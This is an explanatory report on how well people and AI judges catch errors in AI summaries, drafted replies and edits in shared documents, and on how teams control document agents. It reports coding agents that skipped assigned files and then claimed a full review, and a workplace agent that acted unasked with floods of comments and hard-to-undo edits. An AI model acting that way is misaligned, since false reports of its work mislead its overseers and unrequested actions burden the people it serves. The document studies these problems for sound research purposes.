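*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarise 1,000 people's opinions on each of two questions. A trained scoring model rated from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. People who thought most Americans disagreed with them got lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. In a control, the gap between randomly chosen groups was 0.001 to 0.002. The bias is real but modest, and it may matter more in a document with hundreds of comments than in a short thread.

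Academic peer review is closer to Daniel's situation, because several experts comment on one paper and an editor has to decide what to do. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), models often produce "diluted compromises" when reviewers fundamentally disagree, instead of taking a defensible position. Such disagreement seems common. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found both positive and negative opinions about the work's soundness for 42% of papers, and about how far it advanced the field for 65%. This count may overstate disagreement between reviewers, since one reviewer can praise part of a method and criticise another.

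Wang and colleagues try to solve the problem by giving better-supported opinions more weight. A model rates each opinion for how specific, rational, well justified and academically plausible it is. When opinions conflict, those rated below a threshold lose weight, and the weakest count half as much as well-supported ones. The method then adjusts the weights for the quality of each review as a whole. This improved the summaries of peer reviews.

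In an office, the same method could make things worse. Lena's one-sentence comment gives no reasons, but it should outweigh Marcus's long and thoughtful one because her job allows her to stop the launch. An assistant can't weigh the comments properly unless it knows who can say no, and that information is often missing from the document.

### Missing points are harder to detect than false ones

The more a summary compresses, the more important content it tends to leave out. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in medical summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B, using GPT-5 to label the errors. For X-ray findings, which averaged eight sentences, 9.3% of the source sentences were important but missing from the summary. For the records behind hospital discharge summaries, which averaged 359 sentences, the figure was 61.0%. A three-line summary of two hundred comments will probably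 leave out important points too.

A summary can also cover nearly everything and still be inaccurate. Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared three models' summaries of 114 meetings for Cisco in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*. GPT-5.1 scored 0.942 out of 1 for coverage. The highest accuracy score was only 0.583, from GPT-4.1-mini, and the differences in accuracy between the models could be due to chance.

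One obvious safeguard is to have a second AI model compare the summary with its source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. They removed a fact from one note in 298 pairs, and added or altered something in the other 202. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, counting a tie as half.

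Fox and colleagues compared eight versions of a judge on a test where guessing would score 0.50. The versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The results were no better when a judge was given one note at a time, as it would be in practice. The version that did best on pairs of notes flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the notes with nothing wrong.

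According to the researchers, the judge can look up a false statement but has nothing to look up when a fact is missing. A model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Two versions of this method still missed most of the notes with omissions. One caught 24.6% of them, with false alarms on 2.7% of the correct notes, and the other caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

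Daniel could use the same idea by asking the assistant for a list of every open comment, with its author and the change that person wants, and comparing it with the summary. Nobody seems to have tested this on comments, and the check fails if the list is also incomplete. Reading the comments themselves is safer for the few threads that could stop a project.

Editors could also help by highlighting comments that a summary has probably missed. Bedi and colleagues tried something similar with medical summaries. Across 75 reviews, clinicians found 79.0% of omissions when the software marked important source sentences that seemed to be missing, compared with 50.4% when it didn't. The reviews took no longer, though the researchers call the study preliminary.

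### Confirming a launch in someone's name

One of Google's sample prompts is "Reply to the thread confirming that we're approved to launch on April 1". The user supplies the claim that the launch is approved, and Gemini only has to word the reply. Nothing in Google's announcement suggests that Gemini checks whether anyone has approved the launch.

If Daniel has just read that Lena's concern is resolved, he might type this prompt in good faith. The reply then repeats the private summary's mistake in public, as a statement from the plan's owner. Priya may book advertising because of it, and Lena may conclude that somebody senior has overruled her.

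Before posting the reply, Daniel should check:

- who approved the launch, and whether that person had the authority to do so
- whether the approval came with conditions, such as the provider's signature
- whether "we" means his team or the whole company
- whether the plan has changed since the approval
- whether the draft contains anything he didn't ask for, such as "all reviewers have signed off" or a promise to send details by Friday

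The last check is easy to skip when the rest of the draft is correct, but the invented tasks and deadlines in Khairy and colleagues' meetings suggest it is worth making.

When a user asks Gemini to reply with a link to a file, Gemini has to find the file, so the sender should open it to check that it is the latest version and answers the question. Models have become much better at the mechanical parts of this work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of AI agents on office tasks, found that agents had almost stopped sending emails to the wrong address, a common mistake in early 2024, but still sometimes misread the data they retrieved. When asked whether one figure had grown by more than another, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the first figure's percentage growth with the second figure's latest value.

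### Physicians missed most errors in drafted replies

The best evidence on whether people check drafted replies comes from medicine, where many health systems use AI to draft answers to patients' messages. Biro and colleagues planted errors in such drafts in a 2025 study. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

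- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug

For each of the four flawed drafts, at least 65% of the physicians missed the error, and between 35% and 45% sent the draft unchanged. Only one physician caught all four errors.

These figures also show that people can edit a draft and still miss an error in it. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, but no more than nine sent each flawed draft untouched, so at least four changed something and left the error in. A colleague who sees that Daniel has reworded a reply can't assume he has checked it.

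In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suspected that the many correct drafts had made the physicians less watchful, a form of automation bias.

People may not share the AI judges' particular difficulty in spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues report that Biro's physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and objective mistakes. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, suggests instead that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to spot. Biro's study included only four planted errors, too few to settle the question.

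### Do the medical results apply to office documents?

The exact percentages don't apply to comment replies, because the physicians were answering invented patients in an experiment and needed medical knowledge to see what was wrong. Daniel may already know whether the launch has approval, which should make a false confirmation easier to catch. But a two-line reply in a comment thread looks less important than medical advice, so he may read it less carefully. People replying to comments can probably still read a fluent draft, approve it and miss a serious error, as physicians did despite being trained to look for such errors.

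Clinicians also seem to be choosier in real work than in the simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise reports that use was low in real pilots and that nearly all drafts needed editing. Low use limits the harm from bad drafts, but it doesn't show that people catch the errors in the drafts they do use.

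In the New York study, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that were never answered, and this gave staff more to review. Gemini's automatic replies in Google Docs could add to people's work in the same way.

Sometimes a comment thread needs a question more than an answer. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that in a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real patient messages, AI drafts often skipped the follow-up questions a physician would ask. The best reply to Lena's thread might be "Has the provider signed yet?", but a user who asks for a confirmation is unlikely to get that question.

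There may not yet be a published study that directly tests summaries of comments in shared documents. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) studied a similar setting, giving 30 people in 14 groups a shared editor with AI agents for a week. Its questionnaires measured the editor's usability and support for creative work, so they can't show whether a summary left out somebody's objection.

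## Do people notice flawed suggestions before accepting them?

People often don't notice flawed suggestions before accepting them. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), university students received both sound and flawed AI suggestions on their own writing and accepted 65% of the flawed ones. A second group, who had to write a reason for each decision, accepted 41%.

People sometimes accept a flawed suggestion without judging whether it is right, which is called uncritical uptake. They also sometimes check a suggestion carefully and still miss the flaw, and telling them to pay more attention may not help. All the experiments in this section tested people working alone. There don't seem to be any on co-authors reviewing an assistant's edits to a shared document.

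### Why accepting is easier than checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it produces two kinds of error: following wrong advice and missing a problem because the tool didn't flag it. In a shared report, an editor might accept a suggestion that replaces a correct date with a wrong one. Or she might ask the assistant to review the budget section, get comments only on the wording, and assume the totals are right.

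Accepting every edit also takes much less work than accepting only the good ones. Suppose an assistant proposes 30 edits and three of them are wrong. The user can accept the whole list with one click, but accepting only the 27 good edits means reading all 30, comparing each with the original and perhaps looking something up. Tao and colleagues point out that commercial assistants typically present a long list of revisions, followed by a single prompt on whether to apply them all.

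Google Docs offers the same shortcut for Gemini's suggestions. In Word, Copilot's direct edits stay in the document unless the user rejects them.

People tend to avoid the effort of checking suggestions. Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analysed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across many kinds of task, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. Skipping the checks can be sensible. If an assistant has corrected the commas in an internal note, checking each one may be more trouble than any mistake would be. But if the list contains 29 comma corrections and a new delivery date, a user who accepts them all unchecked may not notice that the date has changed.

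### An experiment with four flawed suggestions out of eight

Tao and colleagues ran their experiment in a data science course at a US university. Students had up to 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 then wrote eight suggestions for each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The students saw all eight at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes, and chose which ones the AI should carry out.

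The table describes the four flaws, with an invented example of how each might look in an office document.

| Flaw | What the suggestion did | A similar error at work |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references | Citing a market survey that doesn't exist |
| Decontextualization | Recommended an irrelevant source of data | Adding sales figures from a country the report doesn't cover |
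| Invalid inference | Interpreted possible results illogically | Treating higher sales after a campaign as proof that the campaign worked |
| Genre mismatch | Moved the central hypothesis behind a long background section | Putting a memo's recommendation on its last page |

The researchers randomly assigned students to different ways of deciding on suggestions. They mainly compared students who clicked to accept or reject each suggestion with students who also had to write a brief reason each time.

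| | Decision only (65 students) | Decision and reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65%, or about 2.6 of 4 | 41%, or about 1.6 of 4 |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81%, or about 3.2 of 4 | 86%, or about 3.4 of 4 |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |
| Median time to decide, for students who didn't accept all eight | 2.0 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

Writing reasons therefore led students to accept about one fewer flawed suggestion each, and acceptance fell for all four types of flaw. They accepted at least as many sound suggestions as the group that gave no reasons (the small increase could be due to chance), so they hadn't simply become more suspicious of everything. Even so, about a third of the suggestions they accepted were flawed, compared with about 45% in the other group.

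Giving reasons added about three minutes for eight suggestions, or 22 seconds each. At that pace, it would add about 22 minutes for a list of 60 edits.

A third group, of 62 students, could accept all, reject all or accept some of the suggestions, which is closer to the choice in commercial tools. Twenty of them (32%) accepted everything. A configuration error then prevented students who chose "accept some" from selecting more than one suggestion. The error didn't affect the 32% figure, but it's unknown how many flawed suggestions the group would have accepted with a working menu.

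Of the students who decided on each suggestion separately without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight, almost the same share as in the accept-all group. Tao and colleagues had expected separate decisions to lower that share. An "Accept" button beside each edit may therefore do little by itself to stop people from accepting every suggestion.

It isn't clear why writing reasons helped. It took time, and being asked for a reason may have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the researchers warn against treating 65% or 41% as estimates for ordinary use. With fewer flawed suggestions, fewer bad edits would reach the text, but people might also be less alert to them.

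### Many of the written reasons were shallow

When students accepted a flawed suggestion, their most common reason was vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a general rule, for example that more evidence always strengthens an argument, without asking whether this evidence strengthened theirs. Some repeated the AI's claim that the change would improve the flow.

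Rejections could come with just as little explanation. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, which may have been a considered judgement or a quick way to finish.

The fabricated theory is the most worrying case. Only 14 of the 64 students rejected it and mentioned a possible factual problem. A few had tried to find the source, others knew enough about learning theory to see that the claim was wrong, and some were unsure it was true. Twenty-four students objected that the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them had no other objection.

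Those 18 students made the right decision, but for a reason that wouldn't help them catch an invented source that supported their case. Such a source is arguably more dangerous because an author has less reason to question it. Students did better with the invalid inference, and 22 spotted the faulty logic. They could find that flaw by thinking about the suggestion, whereas identifying an invented reference usually takes a search or prior knowledge.

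Tao and colleagues also worry that an extra step like this mostly helps people who already know the subject. They couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous and they hadn't measured students' prior knowledge. They also didn't assess whether the revised proposals were better.

### Other extra steps have had mixed results

Designers call a deliberate extra step like this "friction". The idea is older than AI writing assistants. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. With friction, people had to click to see the advice, choose for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

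When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with friction. People without AI did best on those meals, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people with friction and 8% for people who saw the advice immediately. Friction recovered just under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

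Another approach is to explain only part of a suggestion, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with this approach. In one, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. The partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions.

The results are less encouraging for longer documents. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising meeting minutes. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step failed, some did both, and some only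 clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered a failed step missed the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed". When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than no friction. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that either question helped.

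One possible explanation is that the questions didn't always direct people to the problem. Participants could answer about any step in the plan, including one with nothing wrong, whereas Tao's students had to give a reason for the change they were about to accept.

### People can be confident and still miss the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) described what goes wrong when people do check. The researchers had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic check that participants had to run. The researchers had told participants that this check covered only basic functions.

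In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the provided example would not reveal the error. It would show up if someone entered a charge and an equal refund, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). The table shows where the other attempts failed.

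| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Checked a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than the task required, so most weren't accepting the code blindly. But in 34 of the 43 failed attempts (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high when participants missed a defect as when they fixed it. So a colleague's assurance that an edit "looks fine" may mean little unless you know what the colleague checked.

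A later paper, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), cites the experiment as showing that people missed defects because they ran generic checks instead of producing diagnostic evidence. That describes 34 of the 43 failures reasonably well. In the other nine, the participant had the evidence but either misread it or failed to correct the code, so better evidence would not have been enough.

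Some participants asked the agent to check its own work. This can help if the person understands what the agent tested, but an agent's report of a review isn't proof that it did one. Wang, Wen and colleagues mention another study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents reported a full review or didn't disclose that they had skipped files.

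Participants who caught the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes per task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Lots of clicks and follow-up questions are a poor indicator of careful review.

After participants saw their results from the first half of the session, they fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28%, though practice may explain part of the gain. Their confidence hardly changed. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose and interpreted them better.

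A visible error also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence at most. If the pattern holds for documents, someone who catches an assistant's mistake on page two may be less careful again by page four.

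It is hard to predict from these coding tasks how well writers would notice flawed suggestions. Programmers can test code by running it, and the tasks had right answers. A sentence in a report may have no such test or right answer, but its author may know the subject much better than these participants knew the code.

### Would experts or accountable authors do better?

Professionals working on their own reports might catch more flaws than students and volunteers, because they have more knowledge and more at stake. Knowledge does seem to help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

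Expertise reduces the problem in medicine too, but doesn't remove it. The physicians who reviewed drafted replies to patients missed most of the planted errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Very experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

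Pathologists were more resistant in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). In 560 assessments with AI advice, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' results, because the 560 include cases where the advice was right. In another 29 cases, the AI led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

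Experts can also gain from an assistant overall while becoming worse at resisting its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, so the citations may not have caused the difference. The result is still a reason for caution about the citations Microsoft has added to Copilot's answers in Word, because citations make an answer easier to believe without checking, even though they also make it easier to check.

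The effect of accountability is harder to judge, because none of these experiments compared people who would answer for the result with people who wouldn't. Tao's students were revising their own text, but nobody graded it. One participant in the coding experiment admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. An author whose name is on a contract would probably be more careful.

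In a shared document, however, the accountable person may not know enough to spot the error. Suppose an engineer has written that a battery lasts "up to 40 hours in standby", and the project manager accepts Gemini's shorter version, "lasts 40 hours". The manager may care a great deal about accuracy but not know why "in standby" matters. The engineer would notice the problem, but can't see Gemini's suggestion until the manager has accepted it.

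### Will people resent the extra step or stop thinking about it?

Users rate systems with friction less favorably, though the experiments suggest the difference is modest. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On a five-point scale, people rated the system's complexity at 2.95 with friction and 2.64 without it. With friction, they also reported slightly less trust in the system and slightly less desire to use it, but those differences could be due to chance. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from the extra steps.

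In the writing tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall mental effort between people with and without friction. They also interviewed 12 other people who had tried both kinds of question and the version without any. Ten preferred one of the questions and one preferred no friction. For everyday tools, two wanted no friction by default. One participant found the question about assumptions "more annoying than helpful".

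The participants spent about an hour in a paid study. People who have to explain every small edit in their everyday work may be less patient.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to whether friction works. Participants in the larger experiment rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination didn't make their feedback significantly more accurate. In Buçinca's experiment, people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

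The other danger is that people will give reasons without much thought, and even Tao's single session showed signs of this. Ten of the 64 students who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions. They took a median of two minutes to decide, compared with almost five for the others. The reasons these ten gave were typically short and sometimes identical. Some instructors in Australia already require students to justify each use of AI output in 50 to 75 words, according to Tao and colleagues. Without a longer study, nobody knows how thoughtful those entries are by the end of a term.

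Giving reasons may take longer to become routine if people are asked for them less often. A team could require a reason only when an edit changes a number, a name, a source or a promise, and let people accept spelling corrections in bulk. This would also save most of the extra time, but someone, or some software, would have to recognise which edits change the meaning.

### How often do people accept suggestions in real editors?

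Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have published how often people accept Gemini's or Copilot's edits, or how many accepted edits are wrong. The nearest evidence is students' own reports. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 156 students in Pakistan in which 35% said they accepted AI suggestions for academic writing without critically evaluating them. They also cite a case study in which students at a private language institute in China described clicking "accept, accept" on everything ChatGPT proposed. Neither source shows how many of the suggestions were flawed.

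An acceptance rate alone wouldn't show whether people notice flawed suggestions. Tao's students accepted about 73% of all suggestions, sound and flawed, without giving reasons and about 64% when reasons were required. When they had to give reasons, they accepted fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones, but a company that saw only the two overall rates might conclude that the requirement had made its assistant less useful. To find out whether people notice errors, the company would have to check a sample of accepted edits against the original text and its sources.

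## How do teams share control when an assistant works in their document?

Teams seem to keep control by calling on the assistant only when a member wants something and by deciding themselves what enters the text. It is less clear who in the team checks what the assistant wrote. The most relevant evidence comes from *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, a study in which Florian Lehmann, Krystsina Shauchenka and Daniel Buschek gave 14 teams a shared editor with built-in AI agents for a week. They recorded who asked for suggestions, who accepted them and how long that took.

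### Why the agents could only comment

Anyone on a team could create an agent by filling in a form with its role, expertise and skills, or by adapting a preset such as "reviewer" or "English teacher". Everyone could see, use and change every agent. Agents could not change the text. They replied in comments, and a person then chose whether to add the suggestion after the selected passage, replace the passage with it or copy it elsewhere. Clicking "Approve" made a change final and closed the comment.

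Lehmann and colleagues took this rule from research on people who write together without AI. Editing a colleague's words can come across as criticism, and co-writers often treat a section as belonging to the person who wrote it.

Birnholtz, Steinhardt and Pavese (2013), in *Write Here, Write Now!*, studied the social effects of editing in 50 pairs of strangers at a US university. Each person wrote a short statement in Google Docs on one side of a copyright dispute, then spent ten minutes editing or commenting on the partner's statement. The more edits people made, the less their partners liked the task (a correlation of −0.34). The edits had no detectable effect on what the partners thought of each other.

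Birnholtz and colleagues recommend that software present revisions as possibilities instead of finished changes. Their experiment didn't compare suggestions with direct edits, so it doesn't test that advice. They also found that, among people who left comments, those who left more liked their partners less (−0.40), perhaps because they thought the partner's writing was poor.

The effect may be weaker in an established team. *AnchoredAI* (2025) summarises earlier findings that co-authors who don't trust each other often prefer to comment, while those who do are more likely to edit directly.

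The evidence on territory comes mostly from interviews. For *Territorial Functioning in Collaborative Writing*, Larsen-Ledet and Korsgaard (2019) interviewed 32 university researchers and students about texts they had written with others, and examined the revision histories of some of the documents. Summarizing the findings in *Understanding and Supporting Collaborative Academic Writing as a Fragmented Process*, Larsen-Ledet (2019) explains that the original writer of a passage gains "local expertise" in it, which co-writers respect. Co-writers described putting their changes in comments so that the original writer could reject them and stay in control.

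Copilot's direct edits skip this courtesy, and so can Gemini's suggestions, which need approval only from the person who asked for them.

Local expertise also depends on the writer knowing the passage well, and an assistant can make that harder to judge. In *(Dis)placed Contributions* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 32 pairs, each made up of a native English speaker and a Japanese speaker with limited English, wrote an article in Google Docs. When the Japanese speakers used AI editing tools, their partners overestimated the Japanese speakers' English and their control over the wording, which caused tension. A colleague who leaves a polished paragraph alone, trusting that the writer knows what she meant, may be deferring to wording the writer didn't choose.

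### Teams treated agents as territory too

The researchers recruited the 30 participants, mostly students and academics, through their own network at a few universities. The participants worked in twelve pairs and two teams of three. Nine teams worked on a writing project of their own, and the other five wrote an essay about the good and bad sides of AI in daily life.

The 14 teams created 39 agents. People rarely changed a colleague's agent, although the editor let them. In the logs, which cover all but one team, the agent's creator made 10 of the 11 updates. In interviews, 12 of the teams described agents as belonging to whoever had made them. One participant said of a partner's agents, "I considered his agents to be him. Kinda." Another didn't want to come back to an agent and find that it behaved differently.

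Most teams said it was acceptable to use a colleague's agent. Anyone could click to start a task, which was a saved instruction for an agent, such as checking the grammar of the whole document. But people mostly ran tasks they had created themselves, which accounted for about 85% of the 113 manual runs.

Suggestions were more like shared property. One participant opened the document, found several waiting, accepted some and deleted others. The editor allowed this even if the person who had requested a suggestion hadn't read it.

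Seven participants (about 23%) did not feel in control of the text, even though no agent could change it without somebody's approval. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the agents caused this feeling. Some people may feel the same way in any document that a colleague can edit.

### Who accepted the suggestions?

Participants accepted 152 suggestions, a count that again excludes the team with missing logs. The table separates comments a person wrote to ask for help from comments an agent started while working through the whole document.

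| Who started the comment | Who accepted the suggestion | Number accepted | Average time before acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A participant | The same participant | 88 | 1.9 minutes |
| A participant | A colleague | 48 | 59.6 minutes |
| An agent | Any team member | 16 | 0.7 minutes |

Of the accepted suggestions, 136 answered a person's comment and only 16 came from comments the agents had started. Lehmann and colleagues counted 376 agent-started comments, including some from the team missing from the table. Participants complained that these comments were too many and too long, and some people ignored them. A reply to a person's own comment had the advantage of appearing where that person was already looking.

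The difference between two minutes and an hour is partly due to one case, in which someone accepted a suggestion almost 23 hours after it appeared in reply to a colleague's comment. Without that case, the average for colleagues' requests drops from about 60 minutes to about 32.

The clock also started when the suggestion appeared, not when somebody began to read it. A long delay may only mean that a colleague was offline, and it doesn't measure how carefully they read the suggestion. The short times are more concerning, since the fastest person to accept a suggestion they had requested took about four seconds.

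Of the suggestions the team used, 35% were accepted by someone other than the person who had requested them. This share was higher for suggestions that replaced existing text (23 of 52) than for those that added new text (19 of 69). Who approves a replacement matters for review, because replacing text removes words that a person may have chosen carefully.

*Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026) describes accepting a suggestion in this editor as "a team decision". Everyone could see the suggestions and anyone could act on them, but the logs contain little evidence that teams made decisions together. Of the 90 comment threads that Lehmann and colleagues sorted by type, 57 consisted of one person's request and an agent's reply. Only six had a request, an agent's reply and a response from other team members. Teams also talked in chats and video calls, so they may have discussed some suggestions there.

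### People preferred to start the agents themselves

Participants left most tasks on manual, and only 7 of the 67 they created ran automatically. The editor could start a task automatically every five minutes, after two minutes without activity, when everyone had gone offline, when someone saved the document, or after several people had edited it.

Automatic tasks had sounded more appealing in advance. Before the study, the researchers asked 16 other writers to propose rules for when an agent should act, and 20 of their 29 rules involved an automatic trigger. The other nine called for manual control or ruled out automatic action. People may like the idea of an agent working in the background more than having one in their document.

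Several participants said they were uneasy about losing control. One "really hated the idea of it doing stuff when I was not there". Another said people are "always afraid that some changes will happen to your documents", even though these agents could only comment. Participants also had practical complaints, including one who thought a task had produced nothing and found the results later. Only two people imagined giving the agents more initiative.

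One team set an automatic task to run whenever everyone was offline, which spared them interruptions while they wrote and gave them a recap when they came back. But teams have to decide together whether to keep a shared automatic task. One participant expected conflict if somebody switched off a task that a colleague found helpful.

A manual trigger also helps a team because whoever started the task wanted the suggestions and can be expected to check them. When a task starts automatically at midnight, it isn't obvious who should check the suggestions first the next morning.

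### Would other teams behave the same way?

Most of the teams preferred manual control, but these were small groups of mostly academic writers, and all except one already knew each other. A department of 40 people with a strict hierarchy might behave differently. For example, a junior employee may not feel free to delete a suggestion the boss requested. The study also lasted only a week, which is a short time for a team to settle into habits.

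The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A current model would probably write better suggestions, and teams might then check agent-initiated comments less and accept more of them. One team thought the agents were worse than ChatGPT, which would make a team cautious about letting them run unattended.

The study's biggest gap is that the researchers didn't plant any errors in the suggestions. The logs record who clicked "Approve" and when, but not whether that person had compared the new text with the old, or whether the text got better or worse. The study therefore can't show whether two people with access to the same suggestion catch more errors than one.

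### What happened when an agent didn't wait to be asked

In a newer study at Google, *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite design. Their agent had its own account in the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams at one technology company, and it produced more than 11,000 responses over five months. People could call on it, but it also acted on its own initiative, for example by commenting on a document, filing a bug or scheduling a meeting in response to something in a chat.

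The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July 2026. Some found the agent very useful, and one called it a "lifesaver". It found a software problem using an approach that one engineer thought no human would have tried. In another team, it found a design document that had been lost in the chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the document.

The agent worked less well in shared documents. It treated every file in a folder as equally current, so it mistook differences between an old draft and a new one for contradictions. In one team, it left comments overnight marking various passages as wrong or out of date, and the developers spent part of the morning dealing with the many notifications. It also turned casual brainstorming into new documents that nobody had wanted or opened.

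Comments can burden a team even though they don't change the text. Someone has to read each one and decide what to do, and an agent can write them much faster than a team can deal with them. Participants in the Lehmann study could ignore unwanted comments in an essay, but developers may not feel able to ignore a warning that their documentation is wrong.

Direct changes were harder to undo. Qadri and colleagues report that the agent sometimes set off cascading edits in a shared document, and that the software gave people no easy way to isolate, trace or roll back the agent's changes. Restoring an earlier version from the document's history would also remove whatever colleagues had typed since.

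It was also unclear who was in charge of the agent. One participant compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. The same participant said that the agent agreed when asked to respond less often, but the team couldn't tell whether or where it had stored the instruction. If one colleague asks a shared agent to keep reports short and another asks it to include every detail, its next edit may not be what either of them expects.

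Getting permission at the start didn't settle questions of control either. Every team member had signed a consent form, and an administrator chose which folders the agent could read and whom it could message privately. Even so, one participant couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages from it.

Some teams responded by giving the agent small, low-risk jobs first, as they would with a new colleague. Several interviewees thought it should have started that way. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one said. Starting small is also sensible for anyone trying Microsoft's new scheduled automations, although an agent that handles small jobs well can still fail at a larger one. Participants noticed that the agent they worked with was excellent at some tasks and very poor at others, a combination they rarely saw in people.

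The interviews show what kinds of problems occurred but not how often. Eleven of the 17 interviewees were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. Google's developers co-authored the study, but separate researchers ran the interviews, and the developers saw only anonymised quotes and final findings. Researchers have also begun building tests for this kind of behaviour. *CoworkerBench* (2026) includes checks on whether an agent waits for required approval and leaves other people's work and records alone.

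### When anyone can approve an edit, who has checked it?

One participant in the Google study described a "bystander effect" in chat. When someone asked for help and the agent reacted, colleagues stopped replying because "they assume someone is handling it". A similar misunderstanding can arise over an edit, even when two careful people look at it.

Suppose Sofia and Ben are writing a report in an editor like Lehmann's. One paragraph contains the sentence "Waiting times fell in two of the five clinics." Sofia selects the paragraph, asks the agent to shorten it and leaves for a meeting. The agent rewrites the sentence as "Waiting times fell in the clinics."

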